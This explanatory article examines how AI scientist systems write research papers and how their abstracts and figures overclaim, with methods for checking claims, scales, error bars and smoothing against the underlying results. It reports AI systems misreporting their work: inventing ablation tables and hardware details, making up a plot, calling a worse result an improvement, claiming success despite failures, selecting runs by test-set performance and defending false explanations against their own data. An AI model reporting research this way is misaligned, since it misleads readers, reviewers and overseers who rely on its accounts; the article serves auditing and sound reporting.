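# Misleading figures and overclaimed conclusions in AI-written research papers

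## How AI systems write papers, and what counts as overclaiming

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that chooses or receives a research question, runs experiments and writes the paper. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities built the first to do all of this in machine learning, and Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, put its cost at about 15 dollars a paper. A year later, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI Scientist-v2* that they had submitted three papers by its successor to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it under a prior agreement with the organisers. *Closing the Empirical Loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach beyond computer experiments, describing a system that takes a study from hypothesis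 through data collection with human participants to the manuscript.

A paper written by an AI system can be fluent and correctly formatted and still make its results look better than they are. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finished manuscript may rest on a weak comparison, an experiment nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or a result that the system picked afterwards from many attempts. The problem is common, since most of the papers that auditors have checked against their underlying code and logs have failed the check.

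### An invented paper and the terms it needs

The paper and the numbers in this table are invented. In the paper, an AI scientist system proposes a new classification method and measures its accuracy on three datasets.

| Dataset | Baseline (%) | New method (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.0 | 79.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 85.2 | 85.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 64.1 | 63.0 | −1.1 |
| Mean | 75.77 | 75.70 | −0.07 |

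The *baseline* is the existing method that the new one is compared against. A, B and C are *benchmarks*, which are datasets with a fixed task and scoring method that many researchers use so that their results are comparable. Each benchmark keeps some examples apart as a *test set*. Accuracy on those examples indicates how well the method would do on new data, but only if the method did not train on them and nobody used them to decide which version of the method to keep. Researchers make such decisions using a third portion of the data, the *validation set*.

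A *run* is one execution of an experiment. Runs can differ in their settings, code version and *random seed*, the number that starts the computer's random number generator and so determines things like a network's initial state and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed alone can change the accuracy. The invented system tried twenty variants of its method with one run each, and the paper presents one variant without mentioning the other nineteen. According to its abstract, the method "consistently improves accuracy".

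### From question to manuscript

The two Sakana systems are now historical, and their models are several generations old. Their design is still a good guide because their published prompts show what the writing model receives.

The 2024 system generated ideas from a small working program that a person supplied. A language model proposed changes to the program, scored each one for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, and searched a database of papers for near-duplicates. The 2025 system needs no starting program. It drafts each idea as something like a grant proposal, complete with an abstract, before any experiment is run. The draft is used again at the writing stage, where the prompt opens with an instruction to write up this idea. For the paper that passed workshop review, the draft listed planned tests on two synthetic language benchmarks, machine translation and semantic parsing,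 and gave "significant improvements" as the hoped-for result. The experiments covered only synthetic arithmetic expressions and produced no significant improvement. The paper reported this plainly, but the workshop's theme was negative results, and the prompt told the writing model that such results were valid contributions. Without that line, the model would have had a draft that predicted success, a null result, and no guidance on which to put first.

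The 2024 system wrote its code with Aider, an open-source coding assistant, and allowed up to four further attempts when an experiment failed. Code that runs may still do something other than what the idea describes. One 2024 paper proposed a denoising network with a "global" and a "local" branch, the local one working on an enlarged input. Lu and colleagues found that the program enlarged the input but then used only the first two of the resulting dimensions, which cancelled the enlargement. In the workshop paper, the new penalty applied to the network's input embeddings (the numerical codes for each symbol), but the text was so loose that one of the workshop's reviewers described the penalty as applying to the hidden states, the network's running memory. Yamada and colleagues read the code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, so the test accuracy partly measured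 recall of training examples. The 2025 writing prompt does not include the experiment code, so the text can describe the plan even where the program departed from it.

The system then runs the experiments. The 2024 version could run up to five per idea, revising its plan after each. Its language-modelling program used three seeds on a small Shakespeare dataset and one seed on each of the two others, so two of the three columns in a results table could each be based on a single run. The successor organises its work as a tree. Each node is one experiment with its code, results and plots, and each new node is an attempt to repair or improve on an earlier one. The work has four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main research, and ablations (experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes). The published limits for these stages are 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes. At the end of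 each stage, the system repeats the best experiment with different seeds and computes a mean and standard deviation. This is an improvement because it guards against a lucky seed, but it doesn't show how many other configurations the system tried before it reached the one it repeated.

Most of the material is discarded when the system chooses its results. At the end of every stage, a language model picks the node that will seed the next. During the search, a model also ranks candidates by performance, by how training went and by the quality of the plots. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the account of both systems in *Nature*, describes the choice between stages as a pruning of less promising avenues. This is a sensible way to find a method that works, but it has a serious weakness as a way of producing evidence. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026)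 documented that weakness in *The more you automate, the less you see*. In both systems they tested, the 2025 Sakana system and Agent Laboratory, the step that decides which experiments to report had access to performance on the held-out data and favoured candidates that did well there. People can also select among the results. For the workshop, the Sakana team picked three ideas out of about forty, ran each several times from start to finish, and submitted the best manuscript for each. They disclosed this in their report, which separates it from the faults defined below.

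Plotting is a second stage at which results are filtered. The 2024 system had to list runs by label in its plotting script, and only the listed runs appeared in the figures. It then described each plot in a text file for use in the write-up. No part of that system could look at an image, so the descriptions were based on code and numbers, and at least one paper included a plot that the system had made up. In the 2025 version, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, inspects the figures and sends an experiment back for repair if labels are missing or a plot looks misleading. A final script then merges the results into a small set of figures. The prompt for that script forbids invented data, but it also calls for plots that "highlight main findings" and lets the model choose the range of the vertical axis. A later prompt instructs the model to delete figures that do not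 convey "meaningful patterns". Null results often appear as two overlapping curves, and the model could easily delete such a figure under that instruction.

The model that writes the paper works largely from secondhand accounts of the data. In the 2025 system, it receives the idea, the plotting script, the filenames of the plots, and summaries of the experiments and descriptions of the figures written by other model calls. The prompt warns against reporting any result that is not in the logs, but it supplies summaries instead of the logs, so an error or omission in a summary passes into the paper with nothing in the prompt to reveal it. The system also had to fit the paper within the workshop's four-page limit.

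The last stage is review and revision. The 2024 system's automated reviewer, a language model that returns scores as a conference referee would, worked from the raw text of the PDF. The *Nature* version by Lu and colleagues produces five reviews of the manuscript and merges them into one verdict. Neither design gives the reviewer the logs. The 2025 system's revision prompt covers formatting errors, unused or duplicate figures, captions that do not match their images, and whether the text includes the relevant details "from the summaries". This can improve a caption, but it will not restore nineteen failed variants that a summary left out. Some developers build a *reviewer-scored pipeline*, an AI scientist system that revises or selects its papers by the automated reviewer's score, which depends only on the manuscript.

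### The faults and their definitions

Each of these definitions depends on how a paper's text and figures compare with the results behind them, so a reader with access to those results can apply it without judging the language model's intent.

An *overclaim* is a statement stronger than the paper's own results support, in direction, size, scope, cause or comparison. The invented abstract contains an overclaim of direction, since accuracy rose on one dataset and fell on two. Overclaims of cause are harder to spot. The two-branch denoising paper improved on its baseline on some datasets and attributed the gains to splitting global and local features between its branches. Lu and colleagues suspected that the network was behaving like a mixture of experts, a known design in which several sub-networks share the work, and thought the paper's explanation needed more rigorous investigation.

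A *misleading figure* is a plot whose labels, scale, selection of data or caption lead a reader to a conclusion the data do not support. The workshop paper had one whose caption misinterpreted the validation loss (the measure of error on the validation set). Another figure in the paper correctly showed one type of network clearly outperforming another, but the text claimed otherwise, which was an overclaim of comparison.

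*Selective reporting* means presenting favourable runs, datasets, metrics or analyses without disclosing the others that were tried. The invented paper does this with its twenty variants. The denoising paper instead included the results of every experiment, which Lu and colleagues listed as a flaw because papers do not normally show intermediate results. That is a fair criticism of style, but a developer who responds by deleting the extra results without stating how many there were makes the reporting selective.

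*Fabrication* means reporting a result or experiment that was never produced. An early version of the 2024 writing prompt always required confidence intervals and ablation studies. When the system had not run any ablations, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. The invented tables stopped when the system was told to include only results it had directly observed, but it still invented smaller facts, such as the type of graphics processor it had used.

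*Misattribution* is subtler, because the number exists in the system's files but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. Suppose the invented paper had printed 85.1%, its accuracy on dataset B, in the row for dataset A. A search of the logs for "85.1" would succeed, but the claim would still be false. Something similar can happen with whole datasets. Luo and colleagues found that both of their systems sometimes ran experiments on a subset of the supplied data, or on synthetic data they had generated, without documenting it in the paper. A score obtained that way is real, but reporting it under the full benchmark's name attributes it to the wrong data.

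*Spin* is wording that presents an unfavourable or null result as favourable. It doesn't have to include a false statement. If the invented paper described its mean change of −0.07 points as "competitive accuracy and a promising direction", the description would be hard to refute, but it would give readers a better impression of the result than the table warrants.

These faults can overlap, as they do in the denoising paper. It measured quality by KL divergence, which is lower when the generated data resemble the real data more closely. For one dataset, the paper correctly reported a 12.8% reduction, from 0.989 to 0.862. For another, called Moons, it reported a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)". The percentage is right, but the result got worse. This is an overclaim because the paper's own numbers contradict the word "improvement", and it is also spin because the wording presents a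 loss as a gain. Replacing "improvement" with "change" would remove the false statement, but the spin would need a separate repair, because a reader skimming a list of gains would probably still count Moons as one of them.

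## Checking the abstract and conclusion against the results

Most people read a paper's title and abstract first, and many then skip to its conclusion. Checking those parts requires only the paper's own tables and plots:

1. List every claim in the title, abstract and conclusion, splitting sentences that contain several. "Our efficient method consistently improves accuracy by learning cleaner features" contains four: the method is efficient, accuracy rises, the rise is consistent, and cleaner features cause it.
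2. Find the table cell or plot that should support each claim, and mark any claim that has none.
3. Test the claim against that result for direction, size, scope, cause and comparison.
4. Write the strongest sentence that the result allows, and put it beside the original.

The table below applies the five tests to the invented paper, whose abstract states that its method "consistently improves accuracy".

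| Test | Question | Answer for the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Did the quantity move the way the claim requires? | Accuracy rose on dataset A and fell on B and C. |
| Size | Is the change larger than the variation between runs, and large enough to matter? | The gain on A is 1.0 point and the mean change is −0.07. One run per dataset gives no measure of variation. |
| Scope | Do the experiments cover everything the claim covers? | "Consistently" implies many datasets and repeated runs. The paper has three datasets with one run each. |
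| Cause | Did an experiment isolate the stated reason? | "Improves" credits the method, but no experiment separates its effect from a lucky seed. |
| Comparison | Did both methods get the same data, tuning and measurement? | The system tried twenty variants of the new method and one version of the baseline. |

The direction test is enough to reject the sentence, but the other tests are needed to write its replacement. Suppose the system changed the abstract to "improves accuracy on dataset A". The direction would now be right. If accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for each method, however, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points (0.8 × √2). A gain of 1.0 could easily be luck. The new sentence would also hide two losses. A fair replacement has to keep all three datasets:

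> The chosen variant of the method, one of twenty tried, was run once on each dataset. It scored 1.0 point above the baseline on dataset A, 0.1 below it on B and 1.1 below it on C.

A shorter abstract could state that the method did not raise mean accuracy in these runs. Saying that the method does not work would also be an overclaim, because three single runs cannot establish that.

Working backwards from the results to the abstract is also useful, because the abstract sometimes leaves out results that would change how a reader understands it, such as an increase in cost.

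### Conclusions that the experiments did not support

An early independent evaluation of an AI scientist system found conclusions that fail several of these tests. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran Sakana's 2024 system with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They had it research recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. They gave it a small working program that predicted film ratings on one public dataset, MovieLens-100k, and asked for ways to reduce energy use.

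The system worked on twelve ideas, two supplied by the team and ten of its own. Coding errors stopped five of them. The other seven each led to a manuscript, and four of those manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. The check described above can miss such errors because a claim can match its table cell even when the number in the cell is false, and the only way to tell is to check the logs.

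One manuscript claimed success in developing an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was a lower prediction error and a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, but memory use increased. The drop in training time is less than 1%, and Beel and colleagues noted that the manuscript did not discuss whether it was statistically or practically significant. None of these results measures energy use. At most, they show that training took one second less on one dataset, with lower error and higher memory use. A reader working backwards from the results would have noticed the increase in memory use immediately.

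Another manuscript that failed the comparison test concerned cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy by training it several times and holding out a different part of the data each time. The usual form fixes the number of parts, or folds, in advance. E-fold cross-validation, the method being tested, tries to save energy by using fewer folds when fewer are enough. The system was supposed to try two, three, four and five folds, but a bug kept the number at two. It also never re-ran the standard method as a baseline. The results made e-fold look better than the standard method, which Beel and colleagues called impossible because by design the technique can only save energy. A reader who knew the field could have caught this from the abstract alone, but anyone else would have had to ask whether the baseline figure came from the same experiment as the new one.

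The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts but identified none of these serious faults. The counts come from one 2024 model working from one starting program on one dataset, and Beel and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their findings generalise.

Later systems show the same tendency. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, reports that models claimed success despite clear failures and that the writing stage overstated novelty and scope. It suggests that the cause is training that rewards models for being agreeable and helpful. This explanation is plausible, but the paper presents it as a belief, not a finding.

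### How scope grows in a summary

An abstract is a summary, and in the 2025 Sakana system the writing model worked from summaries produced by other model calls. Each round of summarizing can drop qualifiers. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often this happens in a single round. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, mostly abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and looked for three changes that broaden a claim.

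The first is a change from a specific group to a whole category. One original paper concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the claim of safety.

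The second is a change from past to present tense. A study of women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk" of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the summary's wording also turns an association into a cause, so the cause test applies too.

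The third is a change from description to advice. One abstract stated that its findings had implications for government communicators. Claude 2's summary said that those communicators "should consider" using more formal designs. In a machine learning paper, the same changes can turn "raised accuracy on two image datasets in our runs" into "improves image classification", and then into "practitioners should adopt this method".

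The effect was large for some models. At least one of these broad forms appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries of them. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o not to introduce inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The same instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count from 31 to 24, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. A developer therefore cannot assume that asking for accuracy will help, and should test the instruction on the model that will do the writing.

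Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with human experts, using summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The human summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The model summaries were broader than the human ones, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The size test can be applied to the abstract of their own paper, which gives this result as "nearly five times more likely". An odds ratio compares odds, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of human summaries contained a broad claim, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21, which is a probability of 55%. The model summaries would then be about 2.7 times as likely to contain a broad claim, which is still a large difference but not a fivefold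 one.

The measure shows only whether a summary is broader than its source, not whether the broader statement is justified. Some general statements in the present tense are well supported, so a change of tense is a reason to recheck the evidence, which may support the claim. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have overgeneralized more.

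Later studies have measured related behavior in other models. *Generics in science communication* (2026) tested language models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that they consistently rated generic scientific claims higher than lay readers did. It measured how models judge broad claims, not how often they write them. *SciZoom* (2026) had more favorable results. Two annotators compared 223 model-written statements of contributions with the 50 machine learning papers they came from, and judged 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. The two findings are compatible, because an annotator can reasonably mark "improves image classification" as supported by a paper that tested two image datasets. The scope test is stricter because it also considers which datasets were tested.

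People make this mistake too. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimated that 52.5% of abstracts in academic evaluations of AI generalise from the particular models tested to "AI" as a class. A simple way to apply the scope test is to replace each general noun with a list of what the experiments included. For example, "AI cannot do this task" might become "two models released last year failed this task with one prompt". If the new sentence seems much less interesting, much of the original's interest came from implying a wider scope than the experiments had.

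### True results with false explanations

The cause test is the hardest of the five because a result can be real while its explanation is wrong. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) studied this using a simulated light detector embedded in ice. AI agents had to determine whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. They could run the simulation at distances of 10 to 25 metres, with 50 particles per run, and then had to report their findings.

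The physics of the task is known. A muon sends a sharp burst of early light to the detector. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good measure is therefore the early fraction:

f(W) = (photons arriving less than W nanoseconds after the first) / (all photons detected from that particle)

With W set to 1, this fraction is clearly higher for muons at 10 and 20 metres. At 25 metres, only about four photons arrive per particle, which is too few for a reliable answer from 50 particles. The standard deviation of the arrival times barely differs between the two particle types at 10 metres, so it is a weaker alternative.

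Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, carried out 20 episodes, five with each of four prompts. One prompt was open-ended, one required five steps of planning and review, and one contained a partly false hint. The fourth, a positive control, supplied the formula and the physics behind it, and all five agents given this prompt used the formula correctly.

The 15 agents outside the positive control did less well. Three found a timing measure that worked across the range of distances. Six counted photons or used a statistical classifier instead of timing. Two proposed a timing measure that weakened with distance and limited their claims to the distances where it worked. The other four defended their reading of a timing measure with physics that their own data contradicted. Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". It also appeared in three of eight further episodes with Gemini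 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Episode 19 is the clearest example. The prompt included a false hint that electrons have the higher early fraction. The agent calculated the fraction, found the opposite and rejected the hint. It then chose the standard deviation as its main measure, arguing that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the arrival times by 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the muon spread at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely above the 6.52 for electrons, although the geometric explanation predicts the largest difference at that distance.

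The agent also dismissed the early fraction, saying its direction was not reliable, but in the agent's own table the fraction was higher for muons at all three distances (0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25). The standard deviation did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, so someone who repeated only those measurements would have confirmed the result and missed the false explanation. The strongest claim the results supported was that the standard deviation separated the particles at 20 and 25 metres but not at 10, for reasons the agent had not established. Episode 19 also shows that an honest correction in one part of a paper does not guarantee sound reasoning in the next.

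The other three cases, all from the open-ended prompt, are harder to catch. Each agent defined "early" as the first 20 to 25% of the time between a particle's first and last photon. At 10 metres, the share of light arriving early averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper burst. The share was higher for electrons because they had more photons, with a median of 114 compared with 14 for muons. With more photons, a few are likely to arrive very late, which stretches the time range and leaves most of the light in its first quarter. The one-nanosecond fraction, which Eulig calculated from the same simulated particles, was 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. None of the three agents had calculated it, so comparing their explanation with the figures they reported would not have exposed the error. All three were honest about the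 limits of where their measure worked, but their explanation of why it worked was still wrong.

Eulig proposes a way to test such explanations. The checker uses the explanation to predict which of two quantities should be larger under a condition that the agent did not use as support. The checker then looks up the result in the existing data or runs the experiment, and a person reviews the claim if the prediction fails. For example, if the invented paper attributed its gain on dataset A to the method's resistance to mislabelled examples, the gain should grow when someone deliberately mislabels part of the training data.

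This procedure flagged episode 19 and the three Gemini cases. Recalculating with the one-nanosecond window flagged the three open-ended cases, but this requires knowing the right measure in advance. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven does not show how many new cases they would catch. Passing the check is also weak evidence, since a wrong explanation can lead to a correct prediction.

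Asking the agent to criticise its own work was less dependable. The five-step prompt required a section headed "What could be wrong". None of the five Claude episodes using that prompt showed the pattern, but both Gemini episodes did. The Claude result is weak evidence that the prompt helps, because four of the five agents settled on photon counts or a classifier without giving a physical explanation, so their reports could not count as cases under Eulig's rules. The study shows that the pattern exists in capable models, but it covers one simulated task and Eulig alone classified the episodes, so it cannot give a rate for AI-written papers.

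### Deciding what the evidence allows

The last step of the check is to write the strongest sentence the result allows, which requires a rule for deciding what it allows. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) proposes that a claim should be "evidence-licensed", meaning that the evidence provides at least the support that the field requires for such a claim. This standard concerns justification rather than truth, so a true claim can fail to meet it, and an author may have to withdraw a licensed claim when better evidence arrives.

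Li writes a claim as Claim(h, s, b, m). Here h is the hypothesis, s is the strength of the claim, b is the boundary within which it should hold, and m is its status, such as possible, supported or demonstrated. In the invented abstract, the hypothesis is that the method raises accuracy. The abstract sets no boundary and presents the result as demonstrated. The gap between a claim C and its evidence E is then:

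gap(C, E) = ℓ(support that C requires) − ℓ(support that E provides)

The function ℓ converts each kind of support into a number. A positive gap is what Li calls epistemic debt. An author can pay it off with more evidence, or cancel it by weakening the claim, narrowing its boundary, changing its status or revising the hypothesis. Li leaves the requirements and the numbers to each field, so the formula is a way of organising a judgement and not a ready-made score. In practice, the more useful tool is a ladder of claims:

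| Level | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A possible mechanism or candidate | Plausibility and consistency with the literature |
| L1 | Support from a model or simulation | Computational tests with baselines, ablations and checks for leaked test data |
| L2 | Support within the present experiment | A controlled experiment with statistics |
| L3 | Independent support | Separate data or another laboratory |
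| L4 | A causal mechanism | Interventions and negative controls |
| L5 | A general regularity | Replication in several settings, with stated limits |
| L6 | Readiness for use | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, and outside validation |

A benchmark gain in machine learning can support a limited claim about performance but not, by itself, a claim about mechanism. Li also distinguishes literal claims from implied ones. The results may support every sentence of an abstract while the title or a figure suggests something stronger, so the list of claims to check should include what a reasonable reader would conclude.

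As a safeguard, Li pairs each claim that the evidence supports with a stronger "non-claim" that it does not support. One example is Google's Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. The evidence supports the claim that selected candidates acted against particular cancer cell lines in the laboratory, but not the non-claim that the system found a clinically validated therapy.

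Li's rule is to make the strongest licensed claim, so excessive caution is an error too. This matters if a language model is used to place claims on the ladder. *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot benchmark with 96 takeaways from 16 sets of papers, tested how well three models judged the strength of evidence. The models were too conservative, mostly because they had to choose from four strength labels instead of two. Letting them use four labels and then merging those into two could work as well as, or better than, asking for two from the start. A seven-level ladder may therefore be easier for a person to use than for a model, though nobody has tested Li's version this way.

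The three open-ended episodes in Eulig's study are a hard case for the framework because the measured difference was real but the explanation was false. The first step is to separate the difference from the explanation. For simulated particles at 10 metres, a larger share of the photons fell in the early part of the time range for electrons than for muons, and that claim can stand at L1. The explanation that electrons produce a sharper burst would need the interventions and controls of L4, which the agents did not have.

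Li's ladder would move the explanation down to L0, where a claim only has to be plausible. An agent could comply by changing "because" to "possibly because", and the reader would still be left with the wrong physics. Li counts negative evidence when assessing support, so the explanation would no longer be allowed once someone calculated the one-nanosecond fraction. The framework does not settle what happens before then, when the saved data contradict the explanation but nobody has checked.

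Eulig's procedure helps because it makes someone check the paper's claims against its results. A sensible rule is to include an explanation in the abstract only if the paper reports a test that could have proved it wrong. Otherwise the explanation belongs in the discussion, labelled as untested, next to a statement of what the paper has not shown, such as "We have not shown that electrons produce the sharper burst of light."

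## Checking the figures

The checks on the abstract used the paper's plots as evidence, but a plot can be wrong too. In an AI scientist system, a language model writes the script that plots the saved results, and the choices in that script affect what a reader concludes. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, note that generated figures can look professional and still have wrong labels or invalid numbers. *SciFig* (2026), which describes a tool for drawing scientific figures, warns reviewers not to mistake polish for technical correctness.

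Many of the examples in this section come from the three papers that the 2025 Sakana system submitted to the ICLR workshop. Yamada and colleagues printed all three with their own comments in the margins. The paper on arithmetic expressions passed review, while those on mislabelled training data and on recognising crop pests in photographs failed.

### Labels and units

A checker should start with the labels, because a bar's height can't be interpreted without knowing what it measures. A model that writes a plotting script often takes a label from a variable name or the research plan, so the label can be wrong even when the code runs without errors. According to one caption in the accepted paper, final validation accuracy fell as the expressions became more complex, but the panel showed validation loss rising. Either change means the network did worse, so the mistake did little harm, but a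 reader who mistook the rising loss for rising accuracy would draw the opposite conclusion.

The units in a paper's text may not match those in its code. The pest paper defined a robustness score as accuracy on distorted images divided by accuracy on normal ones, which gives a number near 1 for a robust network, but its code also multiplied the score by 100. Unless the axis has a percent sign, the plotted values do not match the definition.

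A correct label can also stand for something looser than readers expect. The arithmetic paper reported "accuracy" but counted an answer as right if it fell within 0.5 of the true value. For whole-number answers that is the same as rounding, but the paper mentioned a tolerance without giving its size. It also plotted a "compositional loss", which measured how much the network's internal codes changed from one symbol to the next. In the caption, the paper presented a lower loss as proof that the penalty enforced compositionality, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Yamada and colleagues called this a stretch, since the paper had never shown that a lower loss goes with greater compositionality.

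A reader can detect a wrong label by tracing it through the plotting script to the saved data, then to the function that computed the values. Without the code, the reader can find a number in the text or a table that should also appear in the plot, and check whether it does.

### Truncated and unequal scales

Matplotlib, the standard Python plotting library, starts bars at zero by default, so a bar chart with a shortened axis usually has a line in its script such as `ax.set_ylim(77, 79.5)`. A model might add this line because bars of 78 and 79 look almost identical when the axis starts at zero, and the 2025 system's prompt includes an instruction to make plots that bring out the main findings.

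The American statistician Edward Tufte proposed a measure of this distortion in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983):

lie factor = (relative effect shown in the graphic) / (relative effect in the data)

Tufte's lie factor is the relative effect shown in a graphic divided by the relative effect in the data, where a relative effect is the change divided by the starting value. A faithful graphic has a lie factor of 1, and Tufte considered anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 a substantial distortion.

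In the invented paper, accuracy on dataset A rose from 78.0% to 79.0%. Suppose the script draws the two results as bars on an axis that starts at 77. The bars have heights of 1 and 2, so the second is twice as tall, an increase of 100%. The increase in the data is 1/78, or 1.28%. The lie factor is the ratio of the two increases, 100/1.28, or about 78.

There is a shortcut. If the baseline result is b, the new result is n and the axis starts at a, the effect shown is (n − b)/(b − a) and the real effect is (n − b)/b. Dividing one by the other gives:

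lie factor = b / (b − a)

The new result has dropped out. A ten-point gain drawn on the same axis would also have a lie factor of 78, so the number describes the axis and not the worth of the result. It also climbs steeply as the start of the axis approaches the baseline:

| Axis starts at | Heights of the two bars | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 and 79 | 1 |
| 50 | 28 and 29 | 2.8 |
| 70 | 8 and 9 | 9.75 |
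| 77 | 1 and 2 | 78 |

The lie factor suits bar charts, because readers compare the lengths of the bars. A line chart shows values by position, so starting its axis above zero is often reasonable. The size of a relative change also depends on which quantity is reported. A rise in accuracy from 78% to 79% is a relative change of 1.3%, but the same result is a fall in the error rate from 22% to 21%, a relative change of 4.5%. A bar chart of error rates starting at zero would show the larger relative change with a lie factor of 1. Giving the change in percentage points avoids the ambiguity.

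The best remedy is to redraw the plot from the data. With bars that start at zero on a chart 10 centimetres tall, running from 0 to 100, the difference on dataset A is one millimetre. That is faithful but hard to read. A more useful plot shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for all three datasets on one scale:

```
Change         -1         0        +1
Dataset A                 |         *
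Dataset B                *|
Dataset C      *          |
```

This version shows the gain on A as clearly as the truncated bars did, but it also shows a slightly larger loss next to it. It has no error bars because the paper had only one run per dataset. If results vary between seeds as much as supposed earlier, none of the three points would be distinguishable from chance.

Unequal scales cause a related problem when a figure has several panels. Matplotlib gives each panel its own range unless the script sets a shared one, and the 2025 system's prompt allows up to three panels in a row. If the panel for dataset A ran from 77 to 79.5 and the panel for dataset C from 0 to 100, the gain of 1.0 on A would take up 40% of its panel's height and the loss of 1.1 on C about 1%. *ChartAttack* (2026), which tests whether malicious prompts can make language models draw misleading charts, lists other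 distortions of scale, including inverted axes, unsuitable logarithmic scales and two different vertical axes on one plot.

Changing a plot's scale can make one result look like two. The appendix of the paper on mislabelled data repeated two plots from the main text with a different vertical range. Yamada and colleagues thought the new range might explain why the system's own check for duplicates had missed the repeated plots.

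The horizontal axis should be checked too. The arithmetic paper reported a baseline accuracy of about 84%, but the curve in the figure it cited reached only about 40%. Yamada and colleagues inferred from another figure that the horizontal axis was probably cut short. The curve may instead have come from a shorter run, since the system trained networks for 10, 30 and 50 epochs (passes through the training data) in different experiments. Only the result files could show which explanation is right. A reader can find such problems by reading the first and last number on every axis, then searching the script for `set_ylim`, `set_xlim`, `twinx` (which adds a second vertical axis) and any step that plots only part of the data.

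### Missing and undefined error bars

An error bar is of little use unless the caption explains what it measures, how many runs it covers and what differed between them. Suppose the invented system had run its method three times on dataset A and found a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The script could draw any of these:

- ±0.8, the standard deviation, which describes how much single runs vary.
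- ±0.46, the standard error (0.8/√3), which describes the uncertainty of the mean.
- ±2.0, a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which is 4.3 standard errors wide on each side when there are only three runs.

All of them are correct, but the shortest makes a gain of one point look fairly secure and the longest does not.

Plotting code can easily produce error bars that are never defined. Matplotlib's function for shading a band around a curve takes an upper and a lower edge and adds no explanation of what the band shows. Seaborn draws a 95% confidence interval around line plots by default, so a model can add one without naming it. NumPy, which usually does the arithmetic, divides by the number of runs when it computes a standard deviation, whereas the usual estimate from a sample divides by one fewer. With three runs, this makes the bar 18% shorter.

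The 2025 system plots the mean and standard deviation of its repeated runs, but a figure in the accepted paper had an unexplained shaded band. Yamada and colleagues commented that the paper should have identified the band as the standard deviation across three or four runs.

A plot without error bars most likely shows a single run. If there are error bars, the reader should find the line of code that computes the spread and check that it does so across seeds, because the spread across epochs or test examples can be much smaller. If neither the code nor the caption explains an error bar, the reader should treat it as missing.

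### Smoothing and omitted curves

Training curves are noisy, and scripts often smooth them. One common method, the exponential moving average, replaces each value x with a mixture of that value and the previous smoothed one:

new smoothed value = 0.9 × previous smoothed value + 0.1 × x

If the noise in successive values is independent, exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.9 on the previous smoothed value eventually reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 23% of the original (the square root of 0.1/1.9). Two methods whose raw curves overlap can then look clearly separate. If the script calculates the error band after smoothing, the band becomes narrower too.

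Smoothing can also hide a collapse. Suppose a network's accuracy held steady at 80% and fell to 60% at the last measurement. With a smoothing weight of 0.9, the curve would end at 78% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60). Comparing the end of the curve with the final result in the table would reveal the drop, if the table uses the raw value. Search terms for finding smoothing in the script include `rolling`, `ewm`, `convolve` and `gaussian_filter1d`. A fair plot shows the raw values faintly behind the smoothed line, with the amount of smoothing in the caption.

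Omitted curves are easier to find. A reader can list every condition that the text compares, then count the curves. The accepted paper had an appendix figure on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. According to the caption, higher dropout rates had not helped. But the figure showed only the best configuration, and the figure's title listed its dropout rate as zero in all three parts of the network, so none of the runs shown used dropout.

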